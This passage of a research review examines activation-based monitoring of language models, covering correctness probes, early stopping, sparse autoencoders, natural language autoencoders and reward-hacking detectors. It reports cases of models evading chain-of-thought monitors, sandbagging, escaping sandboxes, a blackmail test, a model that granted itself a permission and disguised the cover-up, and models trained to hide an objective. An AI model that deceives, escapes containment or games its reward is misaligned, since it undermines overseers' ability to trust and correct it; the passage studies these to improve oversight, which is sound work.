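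However, they measured this effect in their fitted equations and did not intervene on GPT-2 itself. Well-connected features have larger effects in such equations almost by construction, and many of the random features had no outgoing connections. GPT-2 also generated no reasoning, since each activation was an average over a prompt. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether reasoning steps are right, or about current reasoning models.

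### Probing for correct answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether activations show which of a reasoning model's intermediate answers are correct. They used five distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, and split each chain of thought where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each part and compared it with the answer key. They then trained a probe, a small network that was in many cases linear, on the last layer's activation at the end of each part.

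They also measured calibration. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely to be correct are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers. The table shows AUROC for the distilled Llama 8B model, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
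|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME they still ranked answers fairly well, but their probabilities were off by 0.25 to 0.31, probably because the model is right much less often on AIME. Its answers were correct 35% of the time in the AIME training data, compared with 77% for MATH. Across all six models, calibration errors on familiar data ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, although the paper claims they were below 0.1.

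The paper also reports that correctness can be predicted before the model states an answer. On MATH, these predictions were 79% accurate at the end of an attempt and about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through. But predicting that every answer is correct would be about 77% accurate, so the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence that correctness can be predicted early.

### Stopping early

A model could stop reasoning once a probe rates a proposed answer as likely to be correct. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 8B model on MATH, where its accuracy was 88.6% without early stopping. Stopping when the probe's score passed 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. At similar token use, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% when using the probe.

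A fixed number of answers is an easy baseline to beat because it ignores how hard the problem is. The model's own probability for its answer is a better baseline. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites HALT-CoT, which stops reasoning once the answer probabilities are concentrated enough. It saved 15–30% of tokens on GSM8K with a loss of about 0.4 points. The saving is similar to that from a trained probe, though the benchmarks differ, and HALT-CoT doesn't require training one.

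Evidence is mixed on how well probes and stopping rules transfer across tasks and models. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a single general probe did about as well as probes trained for each task, and probes saved 500 tokens on Qwen3-4B with an accuracy loss of under 2%. But *TERMINATOR* (2026) reimplemented another probe-based method and needed lower thresholds for Qwen3 models than for Ministral models. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) found that a rule calibrated for Qwen3-8B on AIME did substantially worse on other models and datasets. As in Zhang's results, the ranking of answers may transfer better than the threshold for stopping.

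Stopping early mostly saves computation. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) calculated that always stopping at the best moment, chosen using the correct answer, would raise accuracy by only 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, while cutting token use by 39%. None of the 44 realistic configurations tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that when a system samples many chains of thought and takes a vote, stopping chains with low token probabilities has no advantage over simply sampling fewer chains.

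### Could a text reader do as well?

The model computes its activations from the text, so a probe's only advantage over a text reader is that the model has already processed that text. The practical question is how good a text reader must be to match the probe.

On hard maths problems, a classifier using simple text features can predict whether the final answer is correct almost as well as a probe of the model's hidden states. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 against the text classifier's 0.77 with Qwen3-8B, and 0.81 against 0.78 with Qwen3-4B. Both differences were smaller than 0.05, the minimum advantage the researchers had decided would count before they evaluated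 the probes.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Given only the first step of a solution by Qwen2.5-3B, a probe reached 0.79 and a text classifier 0.59. But the classifier used only weighted word counts, which don't show whether a calculation is right. The sample was also small, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.84 for the probe. On complete solutions, the probe reached 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five sampled answers agreed and 0.68 for the model's probability of its own text. The same kind of probe reached only 0.72 on the 1.5B version of the model and 0.74 on the 7B version.

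A probe can also score well by detecting hard questions rather than errors in the reasoning. To test for this, Yuan and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. The probe gave the incorrect solutions higher error scores in four ordinary models, though the difference was very small in one. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the incorrect solutions scored lower, but only 14 problems had both kinds of solution, so this could be chance.

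*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides the best test of whether a model that reads only the reasoning text can match a probe that reads internal states. The experiments used an unusual 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. Using the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. However, a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. On a second set of questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question also did about as well. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's performance, because when the model gave one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct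 one higher 74% of the time.

Probes may still be worth using because they take little compute. *ReProbe* (2025) compares probes, which read a model's internal states, with process reward models 150 to 810 times larger, which judge each step from its text. It proposes running the probe first and sending only uncertain steps to the reward model. On familiar tasks, this matched the reward model's performance with far fewer calls to it.

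Probes seem less useful for choosing among finished answers. Yuan's probe picked a correct solution 62% of the time from 12 Qwen2.5-3B solutions per problem, while a majority vote was right 75% of the time. Kirin's probe beat random choice, but simple features such as length and token probability did about as well.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Even a perfect predictor of whether the final answer is correct wouldn't show where the reasoning failed. It could rely on the question's difficulty or the solution's length, neither of which identifies the faulty step. A solution can also contain an invalid step and still reach the correct answer because the model later fixed the mistake.

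Subhnil and colleagues tested how far apart these tasks are. For each failed solution, they restarted the model several times from different points and recorded how often it still reached the correct answer. Let Vₜ be this success rate after step t. The best rate still available at that step or later is

Vₜ\* = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …)

The failing step is the first one where Vₜ\* drops to 0.1 or below. If a solution starts with a sound method and then makes a sign error that makes the rest wrong, the step with the sign error is the failing step. Some solutions have no failing step, either because the model almost never succeeds from the start or because it could still have recovered at the end.

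For Qwen3-8B, the probe trained on final answers missed 81% of the solutions that one step had ruined, meaning it gave them at least a 50% chance of being correct. It missed only 47% of those still recoverable at the end. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, reversed this pattern by giving the ruined solutions lower scores. The pattern therefore depends on the probe's training as well as on what the activations contain.

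Another probe, trained on the 4B model specifically to find the failing step, did not beat a simple rule in any of ten runs. The rule always guesses the same relative position in the solution, because the failing step is usually late, at a median of 70% of the way through. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step. An average of five probes did beat the rule, but under only one of two training setups.

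These results may underestimate what activations can show. The failing step was located using only 4 to 16 restarts at each point, and for about half the solutions, the activation stored for the final step came from an earlier one. Transcoder features did somewhat better at a related task, telling solutions ruined by one step from those that were hopeless from the start. They beat ordinary activations, and they beat the best baseline without activations by about 0.05 AUROC. But this method works only once a solution is complete and known to be wrong.

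Restarting the model from points within a solution is a more direct way to find the failing step. A simulated search that checked an average of 6.6 points per solution came within two steps of the failing step 80% of the time. This overstates the method's accuracy, because the search used the same restarts that had defined the correct location. Restarting also can't show whether a step is valid, because a restart counts as a success even if it reaches the right answer through a bad argument.

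## Can activations show what the written reasoning leaves out?

Text readers often predicted errors as well as probes did, probably because most of the evidence was in the text. Activations would be more valuable to a monitor if they revealed something the model used but never wrote down.

Unwritten information in a model's activations counts as an unspoken thought here only if it also affects what the model does. Activations always contain plenty of unwritten information. For example, while a model works on a chemistry exam question, its activations almost certainly encode that this is an exam question, whether or not the model mentions it. Most of the experiments below show that some unwritten information is present, but far fewer show that the model acts on it. Most also rely on probes, steering vectors or newer methods, with SAEs in a smaller role.

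### Why the written reasoning has become less informative

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It also got past OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with significantly lower levels at most output lengths.

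These findings come largely from tests that told the model to hide something. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganography (reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text) and infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flagging system relies partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to Astra's revealing less.

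The cause of the decline is disputed. Astra uses recurrent depth, which generally means passing each token through some of the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation between written words. OpenAI says this explains little or none of the decline, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts that claim. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", even though it remains the company's main bet.

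In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text can therefore check less of its reasoning, though this doesn't mean that the model hides anything. Lindsey gives this ability as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term attempt to understand models completely. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

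### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, both voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. The lower rate may therefore reflect better behaviour or a better ability to spot this kind of test.

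Steering can help separate these explanations. Researchers weaken the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, because the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. It took some directions from contrasting prompts and others from SAE features. Suppressing them made the model voice suspicion less often, and in some tests it also misbehaved more.

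This is fairly direct evidence that evaluation awareness affected behaviour, though Sonnet 4.5 often stated its suspicion openly. The directions may also represent something broader, such as a general suspicion of the situation. Without it, a model might be less careful with a real scam too, so part of the increase in misbehaviour could come from reduced caution. Steering with a direction for a related concept, such as suspected fraud, would be a useful control alongside random directions.

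*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes similar vectors that Anthropic later made for Claude Opus 4.6. At every layer, the researchers subtracted the activations for a matched control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length in the middle layer. The model generally remained coherent at a strength of 0.1 in either direction.

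Editing the written reasoning can have a similar effect. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model took more covert actions when statements of test awareness were removed from its chain of thought, and fewer when they were added, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Steering can be used to test whether such thoughts also affect behaviour when the model hasn't written them down.

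Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reasoned about how they would be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. These models often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle that the tester wants it to solve. In that case, suppressing evaluation awareness could make the model behave better, so it is risky to assume without checking that steered behaviour is closer to behaviour in real use.

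### Translating an activation into text

Steering can only test a suspicion that someone already has. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in English without anyone having to specify what to look for. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of feature strengths.

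An NLA has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's starting vector. It writes an explanation of four or five short snippets. The activation reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the explanation, without the original text, and computes an estimate ĥ of the original activation h. Training tries to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

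FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients don't pass through the words the verbalizer samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases as the reconstruction error falls. For the open-model versions, the researchers scored several explanations of each activation against one another, as DeepSeek did with R1's attempts at each question.

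A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation as input. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first fine-tuned both modules on its answers. This brought the FVE to around 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that basing the initial explanations on one model's guesses about another's thoughts introduces unknown biases.

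The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable, so the modules could in principle develop a private code unrelated to the explanation's apparent meaning. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning.

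False claims are still common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But these checks cover only claims about the text, and claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to verify.

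### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, it decides not to blackmail him and never mentions that this might be a test. NLA explanations of its activations include the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if the judge flagged even one explanation. The judge agreed with hand labels on 97% of 186 explanations.

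By this measure, the model was aware of being evaluated in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never expressed this awareness in writing. The blackmail test was the only one in which it expressed awareness in writing in more than 5% of transcripts.

The 5% threshold is low for a rule that marks a transcript as aware if even one of its 50 explanations is positive. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be marked as aware by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The researchers estimated the noise from internal coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. That count is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 14%, so results just above 5% are weak evidence of awareness.

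Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers therefore checked whether the measurements changed when that belief should change:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | Measured awareness was generally higher on evaluations |
| Add or subtract the vectors for being tested | It rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations tested |
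| Rewrite prompts to look more realistic | It was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

The results are consistent with unspoken evaluation awareness, but they could also have a simpler cause. Real use and realistic rewrites look different from tests, so a verbalizer that only described the type of text would produce the same pattern. Some of the verbalizer's explanations that counted as aware did little more than this. One noted that a coding task matched the format of SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, but a model can recognise that format without concluding that its behaviour is being tested.

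The steering check is partly circular because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. An accurate NLA should therefore report the vector whether or not the model uses it. The check shows that the NLA can detect this direction, but it doesn't show what an unsteered model believes.

The NLA also missed suspicion that the model had put in writing. On the blackmail test, its measurements were lower than the rate of written suspicion, and even explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. A model could therefore suspect a test even if none of the explanations for its transcript mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

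A link to behaviour would make this case much stronger. The researchers could check whether Opus behaves differently in transcripts where the NLA's explanation indicates unwritten awareness than in other transcripts of the same test. They could also replace "safety evaluation" with "real conversation" in an explanation, turn the change into a steering vector, and see how it affects what Opus does.

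### Explanations that led to a further test

The researchers did try such an edit in a simpler experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the line. The NLA explanations described the reward and showed the model weighing both options.

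They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The steering vector was the difference:

v = reconstruction(edited explanation) − reconstruction(original explanation)

Adding this vector at a single token of the system prompt made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit replaced only the word for the reward, so the vector can't have worked by directly promoting words such as "odd". This is good evidence that the model used the information described in the explanation. However, the effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently could not be reproduced through the public version of the model.

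A similar edit changed a planned rhyme. Before the model began the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the explanations already mentioned "rabbit". Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation could make the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's explanations repeatedly referred to that language well before the model wrote in it. This suggested that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and the researchers later found examples of this in the training data. The discovery is valuable even if some of the explanations were wrong, because the researchers could confirm it without the NLA.

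In a third case, the researchers used SAE features to check what the NLA explanations suggested. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested it had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features affect an output, and found that features for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The NLA explanations mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers think Opus noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

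In one of the more sinister-looking cases, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview added code to a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the code and described this as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and that an activation verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This explanation is plausible, but a careful reader of the transcript might also have reached it. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it may infer a motive from an activation that encodes only the actions. Anthropic described such cover-ups as extremely rare.

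### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic also compared the tools by auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden objective. This comes close to the direct test of SAEs proposed earlier. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (models that score responses during training). One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

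An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target with different sets of tools. It succeeded if it established that the target knew these were documented biases of reward models. With an NLA, the agent could do this without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help the agent, whichever other tools it had. They had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

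NLAs added nothing when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, where it often found the invented paper almost immediately. They also didn't significantly increase the number of biases the agent found. They mainly helped the agent connect a bias it had already noticed to its cause.

The comparison with SAEs is somewhat uneven. Neither tool's training text included the documents about the invented paper, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, which had already learned from them. When the verbalizer received an activation about chocolate in a recipe, it might have drawn on what its own weights stored about the paper rather than on the activation. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which is some evidence against this. A better test would take activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe and give them to the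 same verbalizer. If the verbalizer still mentioned reward models, its own weights would be the likely source.

This may not matter much to an auditor, because either source reveals what the target knows, but it matters a lot for the claim that the target was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

NLAs also require too much computation for continuous monitoring. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The reasoning model that Galichin and colleagues studied averaged more than that per AIME question. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors. NLAs are suitable for investigating a few suspicious passages, but monitoring all of a model's output requires a method that uses much less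 computation.

### Monitors for reward hacking

Linear probes take little enough compute to check activations for what the written reasoning leaves out. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies them to reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Goodfire tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. The label covers a wide range of behaviour, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem, so a high rate doesn't mean that most attempts involved breaking into a grader. When a model reasons about hidden tests in its chain of thought, the evidence is already visible in the written reasoning.

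Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations over simple synthetic code examples. To see what it represents, they looked for web text where it was most active. One passage described computers built to do well on speed tests instead of being fast in normal use. Another was about a machine learning system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps. The direction was learned from code, so its activity on these passages suggests it represents a fairly general concept of gaming a measure.

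But the passages describe cheating by others, so the direction could be just as active when a model warns its user about a loophole. To support its claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking, Goodfire needs to show that the direction distinguishes using a loophole from discussing one. A good test would compare attempts where a model silently exploits a flaw with attempts where it notices the same flaw and reports it.

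According to Goodfire, its probes also catch hacks that language models reading the chain of thought miss, and they work well beyond their training data. The missed hacks are the most relevant to reasoning the model didn't write down, but a text monitor can also miss evidence that is in the chain of thought. Carefully rereading those transcripts would show how many contained no written sign of the hack. The two monitors should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate, since a probe that raises more alarms will usually catch more hacks.

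The claim that probes cost less than having a second language model judge outputs is easier to accept, because a probe reads activations that the model has already computed. Goodfire points out that using a second model this way is slow and expensive at scale, and that a recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares probes and text judges as monitors during training in a more controlled way. The main probe is trained on datasets from outside the RL environment, and its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of validation examples, which is still a high rate where hacking is rare. The judge is given a general description of reward hacking that doesn't mention the environment's loophole. Neither monitor therefore has direct information about the hack it needs to find, which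 is closer to what a developer would face with a new loophole.

These probes all learn from examples of hacking, whereas *Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for a state that comes before it. The researchers built a direction for a task "going badly" without such examples, then steered models with it to test whether this state contributes to hacking. They report that it does, and cite earlier work in which steering towards desperation also increased reward hacking.

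This links the representation to behaviour, which a detector alone does not do. But an honest model struggling with a hard problem should also represent that things are going badly, so this representation is distinct from an intention to cheat. A monitor based on it could warn that cheating has become more likely, perhaps early enough to intervene, but establishing that cheating had occurred would require other evidence.

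### Persona features

OpenAI's 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* relies more on SAEs to study a surprising side effect of fine-tuning. When researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, it also began to give harmful answers on unrelated topics.

To find out why, they compared the activity of SAE features before and after fine-tuning and steered the model with those that had increased most. One of these, which they called the toxic persona feature, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model made it give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced them. The evidence of an effect on behaviour is better than in most of the cases above because steering in both directions gave consistent results.

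The feature represents a general tendency to respond like a certain kind of character more than a specific thought. This tendency isn't always missing from the written reasoning, since a reasoning model given similarly bad training sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its chain of thought. The feature could become more active when only a small share of the training data was bad, before tests of the model's answers detected a problem. A developer could therefore use it as an early warning during fine-tuning, though it wouldn't show the specific reasoning behind any particular answer.

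### Reading intermediate steps as words

Anthropic's July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations deals more directly with individual steps of reasoning. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs neither an SAE nor labelled examples. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here describe how a small change to each number in an activation would affect what the model computes later. Researchers average these tables over many tokens to get a single matrix for each layer, which they can use to translate an activation into words.

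Suppose someone asks a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model might represent "spider" in its middle layers and then answer "eight" without writing the intermediate step. If the lens returned "spider", it would reveal that step. If replacing the "spider" representation with one for "ant" then changed the answer to "six", that would show that the model had used the representation to answer.

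The average can be noisy because some tokens contribute poor derivatives. In October 2026, Anthropic reported preliminary work on an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In its tests, this version recovered intermediate steps of this kind more reliably than the original. The output is still one matrix per layer, so the lens takes very little compute to run compared with an NLA.

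Methods that produce words may miss information that a model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model might be unable to name the trigger even though other methods could detect it in the activations. It is unknown how much of its reasoning a model can't put into words.

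## How far can monitoring by activations be trusted?

A feature can have a sensible label, separate good examples from bad ones in a test, and still make a poor monitor. Some of the reasons are specific to SAEs: they leave out part of every activation, and their features vary between training runs. Others apply to any activation monitor, including a linear probe.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

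A monitor that reads SAE features gets no information from the leftover x − x̂, but the model still uses the whole activation x. To estimate how much the leftover matters, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual score is

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss when zeros replace the activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give these scores for eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Three of them show the trend.

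| Features in the SAE | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered, compared with zeros | Loss recovered, compared with the average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Two SAEs for the newer Gemma 2 2B recovered a little over 98%. These scores are high partly because replacing the activations with zeros, the baseline for comparison, raises the loss so much. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and zeros raise it to 13. Recovering 98% then leaves a loss of 3.2, so the model's typical probability for the correct next token is 18% lower than normal (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). The score is also an average over ordinary text, where most tokens don't depend on difficult reasoning, so it could stay high even if the loss rose sharply at the few tokens where the model notices an error.

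An SAE's reconstruction error can include concepts that the SAE has no feature for. Leask and colleagues found that an SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", which had no counterpart in an SAE with 768. Where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. Part of the smaller SAE's increase must come from those tokens being harder to reconstruct, but the rest suggests that it was missing the concept. They saw a similar pattern, on average, across the 657 features of the larger SAE that had no close match in the smaller one.

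A larger dictionary reduces the problem, with diminishing returns. Doubling from 49,152 to 98,304 features lowered the error only from 1.21 to 1.14. It takes less compute to train a probe on the leftover, or on the whole activation, and check whether it detects cases that the features miss. A monitor can also record the size of the leftover for each token. An unusually large leftover shows that the features describe that token badly, though the reasoning itself may be sound.

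### Why two dictionaries disagree

Larger SAEs also divide the same information differently. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine-feature solution, even though it has no feature for "blue". Similarly, a large SAE might have one feature for checking algebra and another for checking code, but none for checking in general.

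To see how common such combinations are, they trained a second SAE on the first one's feature directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

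Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired features between two runs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features when the SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on Pythia 160M, and 30% when they had 131,000 features and were trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

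Many of the unshared features were interpretable. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where the feature was active. The most similar feature in the other run responded to fragments of words. This is another reason not to read much into a feature's absence from one SAE.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found better agreement between runs in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each, and on average a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Their test was easier to pass because it compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same one. Their dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found higher agreement with smaller dictionaries. In image models, *Carrying Feature Ablations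 Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that between 50 and 368 of 640 sampled features carried over to all four other runs, depending on the setting. Agreement therefore varies a lot, and the level measured for one SAE can't be assumed for another.

In Gerasimov's experiment, some features reappeared in nearly every run. Removing these stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features mostly tracked surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

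This suggests training several SAEs and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features, and after brief further training these reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But recurring features may still track only wording, since a detector for the word "wait" could easily appear in every run. Keeping only recurring features could also discard some that a safety monitor needs. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour would probably be active on even fewer.

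Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features as a group spanned much the same subspace in each run. This can happen because a subspace has many possible sets of axes. For example, if one run learns three perpendicular directions and another learns a direction midway between them, the new direction lies entirely within the space the three span, but its cosine with each is only 0.58, so it fails the 0.7 test. Reading a whole subspace could therefore be more reliable than reading one feature. However, the subspace in this experiment had an effective dimension around 60% of the full activation's, which is much larger than the small reasoning subspace a monitor would ideally use.

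### When one feature takes over another's cases

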